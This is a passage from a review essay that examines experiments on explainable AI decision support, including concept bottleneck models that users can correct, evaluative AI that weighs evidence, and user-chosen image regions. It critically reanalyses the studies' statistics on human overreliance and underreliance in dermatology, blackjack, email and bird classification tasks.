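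A program can also do some of the comparing. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second network to judge whether two photographs show the same species, and multiplied its score by the classifier's probability. For the pine warbler, the second network gave the vireo 0.00 and the warbler 1.00. The products were 0 and 0.48, so the combined model output the right label. Combining the two networks raised accuracy on the bird photographs from 85.8% to 88.6%. Users in the experiment judged the combined model's labels, so the errors they saw were ones the comparison had failed to correct.

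### Asking for evidence without a recommendation

A user who sees several species still starts from the model's answer. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) proposes a framework called evaluative AI, in which the program does not have to recommend anything. The user names a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and asks for the evidence for and against it. The program can also compare the evidence for two hypotheses, which would address the lack of a rival hypothesis in a ProtoPNet explanation.

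One way to measure the evidence is a quantity called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence of x for hypothesis h = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here P(x | h) is the probability of finding feature x if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) adds up the weights of all the features for each hypothesis.

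Suppose, using invented figures, that irregular streaks appear in 40% of melanomas and 10% of other skin lesions. Their weight for melanoma is the natural log of 4, or about +1.4. If regular pigmentation appears in 20% of melanomas and 50% of other lesions, its weight is the natural log of 0.4, or about −0.9. A lesion with both features has a total of about +0.5, which slightly favours melanoma. But if 10% of all lesions examined are melanomas, this evidence raises the probability to only about 15%, so a user would be wrong to read a positive total as a diagnosis.

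*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of this kind for skin images. The user uploads an image and selects one of seven diagnoses. One version lists named concepts, such as "irregular streaks", with their weights for or against the diagnosis. Another uses unnamed features, each marked on the image and illustrated by five training images with the same feature. This version therefore resembles both a concept explanation and a prototype explanation.

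Le and colleagues report how accurately the tool's models classify images, but they report no test with users and leave evaluation by experts to future work. Their results therefore do not show whether people would rely on wrong evidence, such as streaks reported on a lesion that has none. They also did not measure how often the tool's evidence is wrong. Their skin images had no concept labels, so they trained the concept detectors on a different dataset and took accurate diagnoses as a sign that the evidence was accurate too. This is weak support, because a model can reach the right diagnosis from wrongly detected concepts.

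Users can still rely too much on a tool that withholds its recommendation. A user in a hurry could try all seven diagnoses and choose the one with the most favourable evidence, which amounts to following a recommendation. Another might test only the diagnosis they already favour and become more confident in it, like participants in the experiments Koehler reviewed. The evidence against the diagnosis should counteract this, but only an experiment could show whether users give it enough weight. It would have to include misleading evidence and compare the tool with an ordinary recommendation.

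### Letting users choose where the model looks

Some of the matched patches in the 2022 bird experiment showed uninformative background. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) therefore let people choose the regions themselves. Users saw the photograph under a 7 by 7 grid and selected the cells that the model should compare with its training photographs. The interface then showed them the new label and its matching patches. They could repeat this before accepting or rejecting the original label. Letting users guide the model this way did not always improve the accuracy of the human-AI team.

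The 18 participants were machine learning experts, mostly graduate students, and made 1,400 decisions in all. About half of the original labels were wrong.

| | Fixed explanation | User-chosen regions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 39.9% | 40.6% |

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* later quoted the two accuracy figures the wrong way round. The difference between them is well within chance, and choosing regions did not reduce overreliance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Even if its 70 sessions of 20 decisions were independent of one another, the results would be compatible with a loss of up to about five percentage points or a gain of up to about six. Users also had the extra work of trying new regions about twice per photograph.

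Whether changing the regions helped users spot errors depended on how the model responded. Users rejected a wrong label 65.4% of the time when the model then switched to the right one, but only 52.6% of the time when the label stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that users find a label more credible when it survives their changes. That inference is sensible if wrong labels change more easily than right ones, but it misleads users when the model makes the same mistake whichever regions it uses.

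They offer two reasons for the lack of improvement. The birds were mostly centred and clearly visible, so the model was often using the right regions already, and for many photographs it could not identify the species whichever regions the users chose. Choosing regions also gives the model no information about what those regions contain. A user who sees stripes on the sparrow's chest can select the chest but cannot indicate that it is striped, which they could do by correcting a concept in a CBM.

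## 2025 to 2026: concept bottleneck models whose concepts users can correct

In the simulations of 2020, a program that knew the true values corrected the CBM's concepts. Two teams have since tested interventions by people.

### Clinicians with a second opinion

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs, each showing either a malignant melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave a second opinion based on 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Clinicians could move a slider for each concept anywhere between absent and present, and half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The model was right on 88% of its test images but on only seven of these ten.

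Seven of the 12 clinicians used the sliders, on a total of 32 of the 120 cases. The table shows how often the clinicians' diagnoses matched the model's initial label, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| | Cases | Diagnosis matched the model's initial label |
|---|---|---|
| No slider moved | 88 | 72 (81.8%) |
| At least one slider moved | 32 | 21 (65.6%) |

Furby and colleagues compare these rates with the model's 70% accuracy. They conclude that clinicians trusted the model too much when they did not intervene, and that interventions brought their trust closer to the level its accuracy justified.

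However, an agreement rate close to the model's accuracy is a poor sign of well-placed trust. Suppose a clinician agrees with eight of the ten labels, the seven right ones and one wrong one, so she gets nine diagnoses right. A colleague agrees with four of the right labels and all three wrong ones, so he gets only four diagnoses right. By the standard of Furby and colleagues, she still overtrusts the model, while he trusts it appropriately because he agrees with exactly seven labels.

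Agreement also includes diagnoses the clinicians would have made without the model. We cannot tell how much of the 81.8% came from following the model, because the study had no unaided group and did not record each clinician's diagnosis before they saw the model's output.

Agreement may have been lower in the other 32 cases because clinicians intervened when they already disagreed with the model. A doctor who sees a melanoma where the model reports a keratosis has a reason to try the sliders. Clinicians may also have intervened more on photographs that the model had misdiagnosed. For example, if the model was right in 66 of the 88 cases without interventions (75%) and 18 of the 32 with them, its overall accuracy would still be 70%, but the 81.8% should be compared with 75%.

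The statistical evidence for a difference is also weak. The reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Treating all 120 cases as independent reproduces this value, but the cases are not independent because they came from 12 people and ten photographs. A two-tailed test on the same counts, with the same assumption, gives about 0.06.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of overreliance. The clinicians' diagnoses were right in 78.3% of cases and matched the initial label in 77.5%. Since there were only two possible diagnoses, the clinicians accepted about 90% of the model's right labels and about half of its wrong ones. They might have made some or all of the same mistakes unaided.

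Furby and colleagues also report that agreement with the model rose from 65.6% to 78.1% after interventions. The higher figure counts an answer that matches either the model's initial label or a later one, so any answer counts once a slider has changed the label from one diagnosis to the other. Agreement with the model's final label was still 65.6%.

Only 14 of the 93 slider interventions changed the model's label. The clinicians' edits mostly preserved or improved the accuracy of the concept values but did not make the model's diagnoses more accurate. Furby and colleagues suspect that the model weighed the concepts differently from the clinicians. Clinicians who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did.

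### Blackjack players and the claim of overtrust

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack. Each played one game alone and 14 with a CBM that read the cards and recommended a move. Its concepts included the value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Half of the players used a model that recommended the best move on 98.9% of test hands, and the other half used one that did so on 81.3%. The researchers scored each move against a standard strategy, so luck did not affect the results.

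This experiment had a label-only condition. The table compares it with the groups that saw the concepts but could not change them.

| | Agreement, accurate model | Agreement, less accurate model | Players' accuracy, accurate model | Players' accuracy, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 79.8% | 70.4% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Label and concepts | 84.5% | 73.9% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts raised both agreement with the model (p = 0.036) and accuracy (p = 0.042), again in one-tailed tests. The model was right nearly 99% of the time, so agreeing with it more often probably helped players. Each group had only 13 people.

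Another 52 players could change the concepts, and 23 of them did. On moves where they changed concepts, players agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% on all other moves (p = 0.041). Players who changed concepts were not significantly more accurate than those who could have but did not (p = 0.195). Furby and colleagues see a risk of overtrust because players agreed with the model more without being significantly more accurate.

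The 86.7% again counts a match with either an earlier recommendation or the final one. Agreement with the final recommendation was 83.3%, and a rough recalculation with that figure gives a p-value of about 0.13. Even a real increase would be ambiguous, because a player who wants to take another card can produce agreement by adjusting the sliders until the model recommends it.

By the standard that the team applied to the clinicians, the players did not overtrust the models. On moves with interventions, they agreed with the accurate model 95% of the time and with the less accurate one 82.5% of the time, close to or below each model's accuracy. The lack of a gain in accuracy is also uninformative, because players intervened on only 60 of roughly 2,500 moves, and on about one in nine moves among those who intervened at all. Even a ten-percentage-point rise in accuracy on those moves would have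 raised these players' overall accuracy by only about one point.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues compared unaided, label-only, fixed-concept and editable-concept groups in each of two studies. In one, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and in the other, 342 people classified photographs as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person judged ten items, and the model had labelled eight of them correctly.

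The two tasks differ in how familiar they are and how clear their concepts are. Most people have dealt with suspicious emails, but they may disagree about whether a message has an "operational tone", one of the model's six email concepts. Few people know the two sparrows, but a striped chest is easy to see. Participants in the bird study looked at three sample photographs of each species before they began. The instructions in both studies included a warning that blindly trusting the model could make participants less accurate. The five most accurate people in each group won a bonus, and nobody learned whether their answers were right.

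In the table, "≈" marks accuracies estimated from the published averages and regression results. d′ (discrimination) and c (acceptance bias) are also estimates. The unaided groups never saw the labels, so for them "accepting" a label means giving the same answer as the model.

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when the label was right | Accuracy when the label was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
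| Emails, unaided | 76% | ≈79% | ≈66% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Emails, label only | 81% | ≈88% | 55% | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| Emails, fixed concepts | 83% | ≈87% | 68% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Emails, editable concepts | 83% | ≈88% | ≈63% | 1.5 | −0.4 |
| Birds, unaided | 73% | 74% | ≈69% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Birds, label only | 79% | 85% | ≈55% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Birds, fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | ≈50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Birds, editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% | 1.5 | −0.5 |

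For emails, all three groups with AI support were significantly more accurate than the unaided group, while for birds, only the two groups that saw concepts were. Neither concept group was significantly more accurate than the label-only group in either study, so the bird result doesn't show that concepts improved accuracy beyond labels alone. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%, only about three points below the best groups.

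### How much of the overreliance came from the label

Both tasks had two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly on an item the model mislabelled gave the model's answer. Unaided participants did so for about 31% of the mislabelled birds. Seeing the label alone raised this to about 45%, adding about 14 percentage points of overreliance. Fixed concepts added perhaps five more points, bringing the share to about 50%. With editable concepts it was about 40%, about five points lower than with the label alone.

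The five-point difference for fixed concepts may come from rounding. The estimates for mislabelled birds could be off by four or five points, and in the regression the fixed-concept group is almost level with the label-only group.

For emails, the label alone raised the share of shared mistakes from about 34% to 45%. Fixed concepts lowered it to 32%, a reduction Bogani and colleagues report as significant (p = 0.047). Participants who could edit the concepts saw the same information, but their improvement over the label-only group was smaller and not significant, which makes the benefit of fixed concepts look less secure.

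The values of d′ and c separate the effects of labels and concepts more clearly. Adding the label hardly changed d′ in either task but made people much more inclined to give the model's answer. Concepts raised d′ by 0.1 to 0.3, so they may have helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, though much of this increase could be chance.

After correction for 12 comparisons, none of the differences on mislabelled birds was statistically significant. The smallest p-values were 0.058 for the unaided group against the fixed-concept group and 0.10 for the unaided group against the label-only group. Without the correction, the p-value for the label's harmful effect is about 0.01 for birds and 0.02 for emails. In both studies, the effect of AI support also depended significantly on whether the model was right. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that showing only a label leads people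 into errors.

However, it comes from very few items. The pool contained six mislabelled emails and four mislabelled birds, and each participant saw two. One unusually deceptive photograph could have changed the bird results considerably.

Uneven exclusions may also have affected the comparison with the unaided bird group. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 bird participants for failing attention checks, including 130 from the unaided group but only nine from the group with editable concepts. If attentive people are also better at identifying sparrows, the 85 who remained in the unaided group were better at it than a typical sample, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm done by the label. Bogani and colleagues suggest that so many unaided participants failed because they did not expect any text on the screen and may have overlooked the instructions hidden in the checks.

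### Confidence and trust

On the emails, confidence did not differ significantly between the four groups. On the birds, median confidence was 4 with editable concepts and 3 without help, on a scale from 0 to 6 (p = 0.025). Most of this rise seems to come from the label. In the regression, confidence rose by an estimated 0.77 with the label alone and 0.96 with editable concepts, a difference well within chance. In the 2024 melanoma study, by contrast, confidence rose further when explanations were added to the diagnosis. Bogani and colleagues did not report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so it is unclear whether people's confidence ratings became more accurate.

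Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the label-only and concept groups in either study. When Bogani and colleagues left out participants who had never edited a concept, the groups differed on one of the eight questionnaire items. Participants who had edited concepts agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. On a 7-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds.

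They suggest that interacting with the concepts may have undermined trust. People who had just corrected several of the model's errors in identifying features had some reason to think less of it. In the bird task, these participants also classified more accurately than the label-only group, so their lower rating did not mean they made worse decisions.

### Who edited the concepts, and whether it helped

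About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The table shows how the groups as a whole used the option.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of edits over ten items | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Misdetected concepts edited | 22% | 33% |
| Correctly detected concepts edited | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items with at least one edit | 82% | 88% |
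| Accuracy on items without edits | 83% | 79% |

People mostly used the option to correct concepts as intended, especially for birds, but they left two thirds of the misdetected bird concepts unchanged. Even those who edited at least once changed only about half of the misdetected bird concepts.

Editing was associated with higher accuracy on the birds (p < 0.001) but not on the emails. Bogani and colleagues attribute the difference to how familiar the task was and how clear the concepts were. Judging by their supplementary tables, the source of each model's errors may also help explain it. When they gave the bird model the true value of every concept, its accuracy on test photographs rose from 81% to 100%. Every wrong bird label therefore came from at least one misdetected concept, so the bird study tested only errors that users could find by checking the concept list. The email model was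 right 92% of the time with the concepts it detected and 93% with the true ones, so correcting every concept would probably have left most of its errors in place.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 people who never edited a bird concept, the editable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the label-only group's 79% (p = 0.049). This comparison is the basis for their claim that interactive CBMs can outperform a model that gives no explanation.

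This comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups. People who edit may be more careful in general, and the label-only group still includes its careless members. The 30 excluded participants must have averaged about 77% accuracy, roughly the same as the label-only group. Editing may have raised the accuracy of the other 56, or they may have been better at the task from the start.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely to explain the whole result, because the same exclusion produced no comparable improvement on the emails. Their own tables weaken that argument, because they show an improvement in both studies, though a smaller one for emails. After the exclusion, the odds ratio for a right answer with editable concepts, compared with the unaided group, rose from 1.65 to 2.04 for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 for birds. Since editing an email's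 concepts had no detectable benefit, the improvement for emails may well reflect who chose to edit.

Comparing photographs judged by the same person gives better evidence. Among people who edited concepts at least once, the odds of a right answer were nearly three times as high on birds whose concepts they edited as on birds they left alone. Differences in diligence between people cannot easily explain this. But people may edit most readily when a bird's features are clear, and those birds would be easier to identify anyway.

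The gain also came mostly from photographs that the model had labelled correctly. Participants who edited were right on 91% of these, compared with 85% for the label-only group. On mislabelled photographs, they were right 65% of the time, compared with about 55%. Because four out of five labels were right, the smaller difference on correctly labelled photographs accounts for nearly five points of the seven-point advantage, and the larger difference on mislabelled ones for only two. Only the difference on correctly labelled photographs is statistically significant (p = 0.031). If editing did cause the advantage, its clearest effect was to reduce underreliance.

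Bogani and colleagues instead write that the improvement after the exclusion came primarily from mislabelled items, where accuracy rose by five points, compared with two on the rest. Accuracy did rise more per mislabelled item, but these items contributed less to the rise in overall accuracy. They made up two of the ten items, so their five-point rise adds one point overall, while the two-point rise on the other eight adds 1.6.

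### Right labels rejected because of wrong concepts

When the model fails to detect a Savannah sparrow's white throat but still identifies the species correctly, the user may see the error in the explanation and reject the correct label.

Bogani and colleagues looked for this kind of underreliance in an exploratory analysis of the bird study. Two of them checked every concept in the photographs by eye, and their initial judgements agreed 90% of the time. Agreement was 74% for the emails, so the team left the emails out. The team then tested whether people were less likely to accept a correct label as the number of misdetected concepts rose from zero to two.

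With fixed concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of accepting the right label by 0.72. If someone accepts 90% of right labels when the concept list has no errors, they would accept about 87% with one error and 82% with two. With editable concepts, the odds did not fall. The ratio is 1.12 in the text and 1.21 in the supplementary table.

Neither result is significant on its own, but the difference between the two groups is (p = 0.042). For fixed concepts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the errors may have had a large effect or none. The comparison between the groups is more informative because both saw photographs from the same pool. Birds with misdetected concepts may be harder to identify, but this would affect both groups alike.

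Editing could keep people from rejecting a correct label by showing them whether a concept error affects it. For example, a user who adds the missing white throat and sees that the model still predicts "Savannah sparrow" learns that the omission did not change the label. Users with a fixed concept list cannot check this. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

The problem could be worse outside the experiment, because Bogani and colleagues picked photographs in which every relevant body part was visible, and the correctly labelled ones had at most two misdetected concepts. On the 59 test photographs of the two species, nearly 40% of the detected concepts disagreed with the official annotations, an average of more than two of the six per bird, though some of those species-wide annotations are wrong for a particular photograph.

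Some apparent errors may come from the concepts' names. Bogani and colleagues renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand. For example, they used "crested head" for a detector that had learned to recognise a brown crown, and "warm-coloured eyebrow" for one that had learned to recognise a yellowish-brown nape. A user who sees no crest may mark the concept as wrong even though the model has correctly detected a brown crown.

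### When corrections are likely to help

Bogani and colleagues say CBMs are more likely to improve people's decisions when users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to understand, and users actually change the concepts. The main evidence for the first two conditions is the comparison between their bird task, which met them, and their email task, which did not.

It is plausible that concepts help only when people are uncertain, because people who feel sure have little reason to consult an explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of the emails and 12% of the birds, yet concepts significantly reduced overreliance only on the emails. On the birds, fixed concepts did not help people resist wrong labels. The results for clinicians in the experiment by Furby and colleagues fit the condition better. All the clinicians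 said they could diagnose skin diseases from images, and those who used the sliders were no more accurate than the rest.

The case for objective concepts is stronger. People were over six times as likely to edit a misdetected bird concept as a correctly detected one, but only about two and a half times as likely with email concepts. Blackjack concepts are even clearer, and players benefited from seeing them. Clear concepts help people find errors in the list, but the label improves only if the model draws the right conclusion from the corrected list. The clinicians' edits kept the concept values at least as accurate as before but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Adding fixed concepts to the label did not significantly reduce trust in either of Bogani and colleagues' studies, although they also argue that vague concepts reduce trust.

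The need for active use is the least certain of the three. In both studies, participants who could edit concepts were about as accurate overall as those who could only view them. Both groups scored 83% on emails, and they scored 83% and 82% on birds. Many people also ignored the option to edit, including five of the 12 clinicians and 29 of the 52 blackjack players who had it. An experiment that required a randomly chosen group to check and correct every concept before answering could separate the effect of editing from the diligence of people who choose to edit.
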